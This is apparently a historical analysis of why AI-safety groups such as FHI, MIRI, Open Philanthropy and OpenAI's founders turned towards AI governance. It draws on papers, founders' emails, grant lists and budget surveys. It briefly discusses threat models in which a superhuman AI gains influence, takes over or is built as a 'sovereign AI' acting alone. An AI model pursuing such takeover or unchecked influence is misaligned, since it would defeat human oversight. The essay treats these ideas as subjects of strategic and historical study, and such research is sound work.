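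A shared norm of this kind counts as governance in the broad sense. Bostrom's advice in the final chapter is more general, though. He recommends further strategic analysis, a stronger community of people and donors who could act on it, and progress on technical safety. The book contains no draft law or treaty, and a reader who accepted all of it could reasonably have chosen to do mathematical research, donate money or work in diplomacy.

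Other people were trying to get more strategy research started. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggested that an outside researcher list the concrete ways an AI better than humans at every kind of intellectual work might gain influence over the world. They proposed a method, several journals and a person to talk to. The results might help somebody prevent such a takeover through surveillance or better security. The guide lists *Superintelligence* as forthcoming, and the time code in its link to an online bookshop corresponds to 26 April 2014, so it probably dates from that spring.

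In August FHI published Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), on how priorities should depend on whether powerful AI arrives suddenly or gradually. Like the question in the guide, this is relevant to politics, but a researcher could answer it without mentioning a government.

### Dewey's four ways out

Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, came closer to asking what governments might do. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey 2015) starts from the risk that an AI project will cause a catastrophic fast takeoff, a rapid jump from modest to superhuman AI. If every project carries some risk of this, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially as projects accumulate. With an invented risk of 1 per cent per project, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after a hundred projects and 5 per cent after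 three hundred. Making each project somewhat safer only slows the decline, so somebody eventually has to end the period in which new projects carry this risk.

Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly do this:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, which acts on its own to remove the danger;
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use powerful AI to gain the ability to stop others;
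- some other decisive technological advantage.

Of Dewey's strategies, only international coordination depends on broad agreement. With any of the others, one actor could in principle protect everybody, so they resemble Yudkowsky's local strategy. But Dewey did not expect governments to stay out. He thought an effective strategy would have to survive nationalisation, regulation or restriction, and cope with projects that could not or would not commit the resources to solve the control problem.

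If the chapter was written in early 2014, it would be evidence that FHI was thinking about international coordination before the FLI grants, but if it was written in 2015, it might have come out of the same wave of interest. FHI announced it on 16 December 2015 in a short notice, *Dewey, “Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff”* (2015), though readers were already discussing its four strategies online by about the middle of that year.

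Dewey's slides for a May 2014 talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey 2014), already contain part of the chapter's argument, that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a dangerous system. The options in the talk are safety engineering, regulation of some kinds of AI, and radical measures such as extreme surveillance or a controlled intelligence explosion, rather than the chapter's four strategies. Dewey may have worked out the four strategies between May 2014 and the middle of 2015, or he may already have had them and left them out of a short talk. It would therefore be unsafe to count the chapter as a 2014 text.

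In the slides, Dewey recommended gradual work because he thought that planning a complete solution was probably too hard when people knew so little. He proposed improving future people's understanding of the risk, their ability to coordinate, and their knowledge of safety. He saw this as mostly a job for scientists, "with a dash of technological risk management policy". He compared it to climate science, in which part-time academic work had mattered early on, and warned that the process could take tens to hundreds of years. One talk cannot establish what FHI as a whole believed, but it shows that in May 2014 a researcher at the institute, which would soon host the best-known AI governance programme, was recommending only a small role for policy.

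### MIRI goes the other way

MIRI had even less capacity for policy work. Muehlhauser had turned it towards technical research at the start of 2013, partly because technical problems attracted stronger researchers and more academic interest than strategy did.

He also thought strategists had hit a limit. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, he gave examples of questions he did not expect to answer "from a philosopher's chair". One was how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than any AGI at all. This matters for strategy because it affects how long a careful project would need to stay ahead of a careless one.

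Yudkowsky's reasons were different. He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought its builders would have needed to care about safety from the start. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves more than people who would influence others.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the visitors, pointed out that this position makes outreach more important. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development it could be added. If safety has to be built in from the start, there may be less technical work to do, but someone has to do much more outreach to the people building the system. Yudkowsky's view of the technology could therefore have been a reason to work on governance, but he didn't treat it as one because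 he doubted that civilisation would respond.

Yudkowsky explained part of this doubt in January 2014, in a meeting recorded in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard arranged for Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter about nuclear chain reactions, and the Manhattan Project followed. Yudkowsky's impression was that President Obama would never read a modern equivalent, and that society had become worse at handling strange emergencies. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a richer world has more institutions that deal with odd problems and more people with the freedom to think about them.

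Karnofsky also called existential risks "a great opportunity" for donors and said they received not nearly enough funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky replied, referring to the foundation he advised. This exchange took place six months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the publicity around the book cannot have given him the idea. But he was still deciding how neglected the field was, and in the published highlights he says nothing about funding policy work in particular.

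In June 2014 MIRI took its technical focus further. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it would finish a few pending strategy projects and then do less strategy research, leaving most of it to FHI. It would leave most public outreach to others as well, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The plan gives three reasons for greater confidence in this course:

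- MIRI's researchers had made progress on many fronts and saw no sign that more researchers would run out of things to do.
- FHI, CSER and FLI had been successful at outreach, helped by their university affiliations and impressive advisory boards.
- AI researchers had begun to accept that the problem looked important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. MIRI thought they wanted a technical agenda, which it was writing.

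The last reason is especially relevant to the turn to governance because MIRI expected growing public attention to increase demand for technical research, and planned accordingly. Anyone who attributes the turn to attention or money needs to explain why the same publicity would later have pushed other people towards governance.

MIRI's plan was a division of labour, so we can infer little from it about whether Muehlhauser thought governance mattered. In its review of 2014, MIRI acknowledged political challenges alongside the technical ones and explained that it had chosen to specialise. It also credited other groups with "interfacing with policymakers", so some contact with officials had begun by then. But the plan counted on CSER and FLI for strategy research only "if they hire researchers". MIRI was partly leaving the work to people who had not yet been hired, and the amount of strategy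 research in the field could easily have fallen for a while.

### When strategy is not governance

The 2014 review shows that MIRI deliberately reduced its strategy research that year but still published 15 strategic analyses, 5 papers or chapters on strategy and 54 interviews with experts, along with 14 technical papers and reports. Counting these titles would give the misleading impression that MIRI was mainly a strategy group, when its number of full-time technical researchers rose from one to four.

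Older projects explain some of the gap. MIRI had begun nearly all the interviews in 2013 or early 2014, and in mid-2014 it decided that further interviews were bringing diminishing returns. It had also combined strategic research with "expository" work, which explains known ideas, and reported the total as strategy.

Very little of this output concerned governance. The analyses included replies to sceptics and essays on how the world's computing power is distributed, trends in information technology and the size of the AI field. The papers included one on selecting embryos for intelligence and one on the lessons of famous AI predictions. Going by the twenty titles, only *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* was clearly about how well society would cope. Almost none of the money MIRI spent on strategy in 2014 paid for anyone to study laws, companies or treaties.

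Not everyone who wrote about governance recommended it. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter discussed AI politics, but in it he advised readers to look to other approaches. Shulman and Armstrong were more favourable to agreements between states, though they also devoted much of their writing to the obstacles.

An organisation could also publish a recommendation without acting on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy called regulation promising in a survey that MIRI released half a year after turning towards technical research. This was consistent, because a small group of mathematicians might be the wrong people to work on regulation, whatever its merits. But a historian who read only the survey would get the wrong idea of what MIRI was doing.

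The early texts therefore partly support the claim of steady growth. Ideas about races, treaties and regulation were circulating by 2013, before *Superintelligence*, the FLI grants or AlphaGo, so none of those events can have introduced them. The evidence that effort also grew steadily is weaker, since strategy research at MIRI was shrinking. FHI may have been expanding enough to make up for this, but checking that would require budgets and staff lists.

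### Drafts and publication dates

The answer also depends on how each text is dated, because several of these works existed for months or years before they were formally published.

| Text | Earlier traces | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|
| The race model | Abstract promising it, April 2011; technical report, October 2013 | Journal article, 2016 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey | Draft open for comment, apparently November 2012; technical report, July 2013 | December 2014, in a journal volume dated 2015 |
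| *Superintelligence* | Near-complete draft by October 2013 | July 2014 |
| Dewey's four strategies | Absent from his slides of May 2014; under discussion online by about mid-2015 | Book chapter, 2015 |

The race model was formally published in 2016 and the survey in 2015, but both first appeared publicly in 2013 or earlier. The two papers can therefore support a sudden burst of interest after *Superintelligence* if dated by formal publication, or a gradual build-up before it if dated by first public version.

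Using the earliest draft creates a different problem, because writers revise. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser made *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* public for only about a week to invite comments, then hid it while they made changes, so as not to annoy future publishers. By July 2013 Muehlhauser was no longer listed as an author. The journal received the paper in April 2014 and accepted it in November. In a footnote to the final version, Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that *Superintelligence* came out after they had written the paper and that they had no time to take proper account of it. The footnote is good evidence that the book did not inspire the survey, but it also shows that they were still editing after the book came out in July 2014. The survey's general plan goes back to the draft, but individual sentences about regulation may have been added later.

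*Superintelligence* was published in July 2014, but some insiders had a near-complete draft by the autumn of 2013. A historian who looked only for changes after publication would miss anyone the draft had already drawn into governance.

No such effect appeared at MIRI. In October 2013 Muehlhauser was starting his reading group on the draft, which he described as "all about the strategic picture". Eight months later his plan cut strategy research further. After the book came out, he found it helpful for explaining why the technical field should exist.

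## What reasons did people give between 2015 and 2018?

In 2015 and 2016, people who wanted more work on AI policy mostly argued that hardly anyone was doing it. They soon added that powerful AI might arrive earlier than they had thought, and that its developers might race one another. The cost of compute came up late. In May 2015, OpenAI's founders were already writing to each other about beating Google, but they didn't begin to write about hardware as decisive until about two years later.

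### Neglect, and the fear of bad regulation

Oxford's Strategic AI Research Center began as a response to FLI's call for proposals in early 2015. That August, Karnofsky and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy listed the questions FLI had asked: which AI policies were worth studying, how to judge them, and which were best. The policies could be global, national or limited to one organisation, and could monitor software, hardware, projects or individuals. The applicants' own reason was that policy on nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often lagged behind the technology, leaving catastrophic risks, and that safety measures for AI could take decades to put in place. They could have made the same argument in 2005, so it doesn't explain why they applied in 2015.

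Dewey's talk of May 2014 left only a small role for policy. In 2015 he divided research on controlling superintelligence into three areas: technical foresight (what such machines might be like), strategy (what society should do about them) and system design (how to build or contain them safely). He wanted more work on strategy because nobody yet knew how society could best reduce the risk, and because such work might attract people and funders who had seen no way to help. He also considered that superintelligence might come surprisingly early, but he used this as an argument for system design, so shorter timelines need not push people towards governance.

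In 2017, Dewey was in charge of AI risk at Open Philanthropy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he distinguished the risk that AI systems will not reliably do what people want from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors will react to advanced AI. This idea of strategy is more political than the one he used in 2015, but his new job could explain the difference as well as a change of mind.

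Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and, according to its *Research & Updates*, published its first full report on the subject on 11 August. In it, Karnofsky and his colleagues wrote that they had started looking into AI because the stakes might be very high and philanthropists seemed to pay it little attention. They also passed on a suggestion from Dario Amodei, one of their advisers and then a researcher at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley. Amodei suggested that if one nation expected another to make great advances in AI, this could upset relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and Karnofsky and his colleagues understood that neither MIRI nor FHI had made it a major focus.

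They wrote that people understood the risks and the options so poorly that "advocating for regulation would be premature". They worried that their own funding might lead to bad regulation, but decided that it would more likely prevent it, since officials might act anyway and would act better if they had careful analysis.

By May 2016 this worry had become an argument for funding policy work. Karnofsky thought that public attention, some of it exaggerated, had already created a risk of premature regulation. He was interested in supporting institutions that could judge whether governments should intervene, "even if it meant simply making the case against such things". Part of the early demand for governance research therefore came from a wish to prevent bad governance. This fits the explanations based on publicity and on governments' own interest better than any based on compute, because Karnofsky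 was reacting to the attention.

Karnofsky (2016) gave other reasons in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He now gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and said this had made him take present-day technical work more seriously. In one sentence he warned that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might skimp on precautions. He also wanted more organisations with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in different scenarios, because so few were doing it.

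### Short timelines, scarce people and races

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists AlphaGo as one of several reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Senior staff had come to think shorter timelines were more likely, although they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not having arrived by 2035. They reasoned that if AGI came soon, fewer important new developers would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones would have more influence over what happened. MIRI therefore planned to give more weight to its relationships with existing developers, particularly OpenAI and DeepMind.

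AlphaGo sped up this change but didn't start it. MIRI said it had already been moving in that direction "for various reasons", and gave one of them in a footnote. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda for present-day machine learning published in 2016, had led MIRI to spend less time on general outreach and more on researchers it knew at the big laboratories. MIRI wanted to exchange research ideas with those laboratories, not take up policy. Its top priority was still technical, and the closest thing to governance in its plans was a forthcoming paper on practical guidelines for AGI projects.

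Dafoe connected safety and politics more directly in his 2017 conference talk. Some people thought that giving a machine the right goals might not be very hard if its builders had enough time to test it before release, much as companies test drugs. Dafoe found this plausible and concluded that a race could be dangerous even if the technical problem was easy, because it would take away the time for testing. He also repeated a remark from FLI's recent Asilomar conference that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it seriously and full-time. If that was right, people in the field saw governance in 2017 as just starting, despite what had been published since 2009.

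In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, published personal career advice for the field. He argued that the field was short of talent. He thought the important questions were so tangled and poorly defined that very few people could make progress on them, and that most practical policy work would have to wait until someone did. He asked people who were good at untangling such questions to get in touch, and listed other skills in demand, such as Mandarin, international relations, law and forecasting. He advised everyone else to build a career in a position of influence, ideally in government, and to be ready to act if there turned out to be little time.

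Flynn has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed, but it is still evidence of what he thought in 2017. A bigger problem is that his reasons were not his alone. Dafoe, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Jade Leung and several others commented on drafts. Flynn said that their comments had improved the essay dramatically, but that they did not necessarily agree with him. His essay, Dafoe's talk and Karnofsky's posts therefore should not be counted as three independent sources.

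When Dafoe published the Oxford programme's research agenda in 2018, he gave a whole part of it to avoiding or ending a race. He went from informal norms through agreements and treaties to international institutions, and set out four models for a third party:

- an agency that sets safety standards;
- one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions, like the International Atomic Energy Agency;
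- one strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
- one that controls the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

Dafoe thought AI was less suited to international cooperation than other technologies in some respects, including that compliance would be harder to verify. He thought cooperation was favoured by the possibility that all sides would come to see the danger of racing, and by the fairly cooperative relations between China and the West at the time. Shulman and Armstrong had reached much the same view of verification in 2011. On this subject Dafoe's agenda is a fuller version of an older argument, as we would expect if the steady-growth explanation were right.

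In an interview with Creighton that August, Leung still called governance "a neglected mission" and said the programme had no policy recommendations robust enough to offer. The magazine-style article that quotes her carries a correction, and FLI later changed the article's title because the work was "not about regulating AI".

### Google first, regulation later

All the sources so far were written for the public. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made some private records available. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the case, along with emails that OpenAI released itself.

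On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost definitely could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, and thought it could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. He added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints the same exchange but cites the court case as its source, so it is not independent evidence.

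A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and try to build the first general AI. The technology would be used for the good of the world, and when it was not obvious how to do that, five trustees would decide. They would include Musk, Altman and, he hoped, Bill Gates. Altman also discussed a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for rules on AI. He wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was running, then release it with a message that starting the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

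In mid-2015, Altman and Musk were worried about AI and had considered regulation, but they put it second to building AI themselves. Most of what they called governance concerned their own organisation. In October 2015, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. These messages contain little about treaties or legislation.

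The plan also looks more like the small-team scenario than one might expect given what OpenAI became. Seven to ten people were to pursue AGI, and they were short of talent. In a February 2016 discussion of salaries, Musk wrote that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

The trial opened in April 2026 and brought out more exhibits. The Verge lists several that bear on motives:

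- In January 2016 someone had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". An earlier release blacked out the sender's name, and the exhibit identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.
- In May 2016 Google's policy staff asked to speak to Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong.
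- In December 2016 Musk told associates at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake.
- In July 2017, after a newspaper report on China's AI ambitions, Musk wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)".

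These statements make the fear of a race look genuine. Altman had a motive for mentioning Google in May 2015, since he wanted the support of Musk, who was rich and alarmed by DeepMind. Musk had no such motive when he complained to his own staff. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late, in an advisory verdict that the court followed. The jury therefore did not have to decide what the founders really wanted. Musk's lawyer told Michigan Public (2026) that he would appeal.

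### When did compute become a reason?

OpenAI published *AI and Compute* in May 2018. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Danny Hernandez calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Many later writers relied on the article for this point. When it was published, FHI already had its strategy centre, Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority and Dafoe had moved to Oxford, so the article cannot have caused those decisions. If the growth of compute drove them, someone must have expected it years earlier, and there should be evidence of that.

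| Date | Statement | Reasons for work on strategy, policy or relations with developers | Where compute comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Application for Oxford's centre | Policy should come before the technology | FLI's call listed hardware as something to monitor |
| May–June 2015 | Altman's emails to Musk | A large laboratory might get there first | Nowhere |
| 2015 | Dewey's three areas | Nobody knows what society should do; strategy may attract people and money | Nowhere |
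| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy's report | Neglect; rivalry between nations; bad regulation | Only in FLI's question about monitoring |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Neglect; shorter timelines; racing; bad regulation | Nowhere |
| 2017 | MIRI | Shorter timelines; the influence of existing laboratories | A footnote on AlphaGo's "copious compute" |
| 2017 | Dafoe's talk | Races between companies and states; timelines; neglect | One driver of progress among several |
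| September 2017 | Flynn's essay | Scarce talent; perhaps a short window for action | Nowhere in the main text |
| August 2018 | Leung, in Creighton | Neglect; the role of private firms | The programme was studying who owns the hardware |

Dafoe named compute as something that speeds up AI, and FLI named it as something an inspector might watch. The compute explanation needs a more specific claim, that AGI will take so much hardware that only a few rich companies can build it. That claim does not appear in any of the table's documents from 2015 and 2016.

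Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, came to believe something close to it, and his emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show his view changing. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He said computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought ideas came from top people, and that big clusters of machines were well worth having, but "they play a less important role".

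On 12 June 2017 he gave a different account. A large cluster had once helped only with running many experiments at the same time, he said, and this was so small an advantage that a university laboratory could compete with Google. Recently, laboratories had become able to join hundreds of processors and run one experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later he wrote that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000, and thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. By January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and "possibly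 even sufficient".

This is unusually good evidence because Sutskever addressed the same question twice, sixteen months apart, to the same reader, so the difference can't come from a change in who was answering. He also gave a technical reason for changing his mind, and that reason was recent. But in July 2017 he was arguing for a much bigger budget, and someone asking for hardware will stress what hardware can do. The setting may have influenced his earlier email too, because he was answering a message in which Musk urged OpenAI to seek out the best people in the world.

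There are some earlier hints. In January 2016 Sutskever worried that someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" might use openly published research to build an unsafe AI. That September OpenAI negotiated to buy $60 million worth of computing from Microsoft for $10 million, and his colleagues wanted to be sure the capacity would be available. They plainly valued compute, but had not yet written that it would decide who could take part.

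Amodei is the most obvious person who could have brought the expectation to Open Philanthropy by another route. He was an adviser there in 2015 and later co-wrote *AI and Compute*. He had also remarked in 2013 that the first machine to match human vision would probably be Google's. But the idea that Karnofsky and his colleagues credited to him in August 2015 was about rivalry between nations. He may also have talked to them about compute, but if so, they left it out of the report.

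The expectation that a large company would build AGI appeared early, and people first reached it without arguments about compute. Altman and Musk believed in 2015 and 2016 that Google had the talent and the money. MIRI argued in 2017 that there was too little time for newcomers. Sutskever's argument about hardware came last and strengthened a conclusion that others had already drawn. Either of the earlier arguments would have given governance a few identifiable companies to act on. The compute explanation therefore fits the decisions of 2015 and 2016 poorly if it rests on hardware costs, but fits them better if it only requires people to have expected AGI from big laboratories. It could still account for some of the growth in 2017 and 2018.

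### Donors, recruits and judges

Altman and Musk were frank that their public reasons were meant to help them recruit. Three days before they announced OpenAI, Musk told Altman that the opening paragraphs mattered because "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the drafts they exchanged that day, they promised to benefit humanity and spread AI widely, but didn't mention Google, the rival from Altman's first email. Brockman had already suggested that they present themselves as a neutral group and talk about humanity winning rather than any one company, since this would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. In January 2016, Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, though sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

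The public reasons may still have been real. In private, Musk said similar things about concentrated power, and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever risked losing both Musk and Altman by objecting that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI. But someone reading only the announcement would not learn about the fear of Google.

Policy work could also help OpenAI's reputation while meeting a need among officials. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He listed four ways to keep it, including giving governments trusted, unbiased advice, because he often heard that governments mistrusted recommendations from companies.

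Open Philanthropy had to consider a different audience, AI researchers. Before his May 2016 post, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations with researchers they did not know well, and held 25. He feared that talk of risk might lead to regulation and turn researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject. Anyone in his position who privately favoured strict rules would have had good reason not to say so. The scarcity of calls for regulation in these years is therefore poor evidence that nobody wanted it.

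Flynn was a recruiter, so he had a reason to say that talent was needed. But he also told the large majority of his readers, including extremely able ones, that they would probably not be able to contribute directly for the time being, which he would have left out if he had only wanted more applications.

Lawyers and companies chose which emails to release, and they chose them to support their arguments. In March 2024 OpenAI published messages to show that Musk had supported its plans to raise far more money, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The trial was about whether the founders had set up a charitable trust and then broken it, so messages about control, money and non-profit status were relevant, and messages about policy mostly were not. The released emails don't mention Altman's regulation letter after June 2015,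 but he may have gone on discussing it for months in emails that neither side had a reason to release.

### When silence counts

A writer's omission of a reason is evidence against it only if the writer would probably have mentioned it. The May 2016 post is a fair test, because Karnofsky wrote several thousand words on why AI risk deserved his organisation's time and included considerations he thought minor. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there was a 60 per cent chance he would mention the cost of compute if it had made him want policy work, and a 10 per cent chance if it had not. His silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, which would lower the probability of the compute explanation from 20 per cent to 10. For Dewey's short note on his three areas, chances of 15 and 5 per cent seem more reasonable. The ratio is then 0.89, which lowers the probability only from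 20 per cent to 18.

Even the longer silence is limited evidence of what changed Karnofsky's mind. In May he was making a case to readers, and the arguments he thought would convince them may not have been the ones that had convinced him. He left the story of how his own views had changed until September, when he told it in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016).

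Nobody in these documents writes that they took up governance because a grant was on offer. This omission is the least informative of all, because hardly anyone would admit it even if it were true. Donors were among the readers, and most people prefer to think they would have done the work anyway. The response to FLI's call is more informative. About 300 groups applied, asking for nearly $100 million, when FLI had under $7 million to award. Most of them were presumably not proposing policy research, and some would have applied to any fund that might take them. But far more people were clearly willing to work on AI's risks in 2015 than there was money to pay.

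## What do grants and budgets show?

In the most detailed budget survey of the period, spending on AI strategy rose every year from 2014 to 2017, but strategy's share of the field's money fell by more than half. Without one line of Oxford's budget, the same survey shows strategy spending starting from zero in 2015. The rise in Open Philanthropy's governance funding is just as hard to date, since it began to climb sharply in 2017, 2019 or 2020, depending on how we count it.

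### Farquhar's survey

Seb Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism carried out the survey in February 2017. AI Impacts, a small research project on how AI may develop, published it in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where only part of an organisation's work had this aim, he estimated the size of that part. He left out mainstream computer science and near-term AI policy.

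The article draws on a spreadsheet with 45 budget lines. Farquhar labelled ten of them "AI Strategy", and the second row below is their total.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $10.5m |
| Strategy | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m | $2.14m |
| Strategy's share | 46% | 28% | 23% | 20% |

Between 2014 and 2016, strategy spending almost doubled, but its share of the total fell because total spending almost quadrupled. These figures are compatible with a turn to governance if that means people did more governance work, but they suggest the opposite of a turn if it means governance took a larger share of the effort.

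Farquhar similarly concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field as a whole. He thought this was probably because people knew less about how to find and train non-technical researchers, and he suggested setting up a PhD or master's course. If he was right, strategy was shorter of suitable people than of money, as Flynn also told his readers that September. This counts somewhat against the explanation that researchers were waiting for donors to pay them before working on governance. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* repeated Farquhar's finding, so it isn't independent evidence.

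The finding depends on the starting year. In 2014 the only non-technical line was FHI's, which made up 46 per cent of the total. If ethics, outreach and training in rationality are counted along with strategy, the non-technical share was 28 per cent in 2015 and 29 per cent in 2016, so non-technical work did keep pace with technical work in 2016. The share passes 40 per cent in the 2017 forecast.

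That last rise is mostly guesswork. Farquhar called his 2017 figures "a very loose guess", and four lines in the spreadsheet account for the entire non-technical increase. One is the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. It spent $920,000 in 2015, but the spreadsheet lists nothing for it that year, $40,000 for 2016 and $1 million for 2017. Excluding the Center, strategy's share is about 23 per cent in both 2016 and 2017, so it no longer falls between those years.

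The article and the spreadsheet also disagree. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but his strategy lines grew by 61 per cent. The two Oxford lines alone grew by 29 per cent, so they don't explain the difference either. The 2017 lines add up to about $10.1 million instead of $10.5 million. The article mentions more than 50 organisations, but the spreadsheet has 45 lines, several of which belong to the same university. Perhaps he revised one and not the other. These differences don't reverse the decline in share after 2014, but the article reports only about a third of the growth in strategy budgets shown in the spreadsheet.

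### One line in Oxford's budget

The largest strategy line in every year is FHI's macrostrategy, the institute's term for research on what matters most for humanity's long-run future. Farquhar put the whole line under AI strategy, although AI was only one part of it and he noted that FHI's work in 2014 included a little technical research. His only source for the amounts was a conversation.

| What counts as strategy | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
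|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten lines | $0.80m (46%) | $0.93m (28%) | $1.50m (23%) | $2.14m (20%) |
| Half of FHI's macrostrategy and the other nine lines | $0.40m (23%) | $0.53m (16%) | $1.15m (18%) | $1.49m (14%) |
| The nine lines without macrostrategy | 0 | $0.13m (4%) | $0.80m (12%) | $0.84m (8%) |
| Only the Strategic AI Research Center and Yale's politics group | 0 | $0.13m (4%) | $0.52m (8%) | $0.60m (6%) |

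The percentages are shares of the whole field. In the first row, strategy grows fairly steadily but more slowly than technical work. In the third, it appears suddenly, grows sixfold in a year and then stops growing. People who agree on all the spending figures could therefore cite the first row as evidence that there was no turn, or the third as evidence of an abrupt turn in 2015–16.

There is a good case for including macrostrategy. FHI's staff had produced the model of an AI race and *Superintelligence* by 2014, and leaving out the budget that supported them would omit the institute's earlier work on AI politics. But counting the whole macrostrategy budget would assume that all of FHI's research on humanity's long-run future was about AI, which it wasn't. Counting half is an arbitrary compromise, and nobody appears to have published the true fraction.

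The sudden start may also be partly a relabelling of work that FHI's researchers were already doing under a different grant. In 2016 FHI's macrostrategy budget fell by $0.10 million while the new centre's budget rose by $0.37 million. The two Oxford budgets combined grew quickly but without any obvious break, from $0.80 million to $0.93 million, $1.20 million and then $1.80 million.

The zeros also don't mean that nobody else was working. Farquhar called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute the main long-standing strategy centre besides Oxford's, yet the spreadsheet has nothing for it before 2016. He also counted MIRI's entire $0.95 million for 2014 as technical safety, although MIRI was still publishing strategic analyses and interviews that year. If, hypothetically, a quarter of that money had gone to strategy, strategy's share in 2014 would have been 59 per cent and the later fall even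 steeper.

The zeros partly reflect how Farquhar compiled the survey. For many projects he worked from FLI's list of awards, so a project could enter the spreadsheet when FLI began to pay for it. FLI's round provided all but $0.02 million of the $0.80 million in the third row for 2016. This could be strong evidence that new money caused the turn, or it could result from looking for projects in a donor's records, where older, cheaper or unpaid work does not appear.

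### What FLI's awards were for

Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists each award, so readers can check Farquhar's categories. Eight of his strategy lines come from this round. The largest was $1.5 million for Bostrom's Strategic AI Research Center, nearly as much as the whole field had spent in 2014. The other seven totaled $0.77 million, and several were only loosely related to governance, such as those on mechanism design for AI architectures, lessons from the theory of computational complexity, and AI threats to the financial system.

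Two awards with an obvious connection to governance are missing from the spreadsheet. Peter Asaro of The New School received $116,974 for *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a project on who should be liable when a machine that nobody directly controls breaks the law or causes harm. He also planned to recommend policies. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons. Farquhar excluded near-term policy, which probably explains both omissions. Muehlhauser's broader definition of governance would include both awards.

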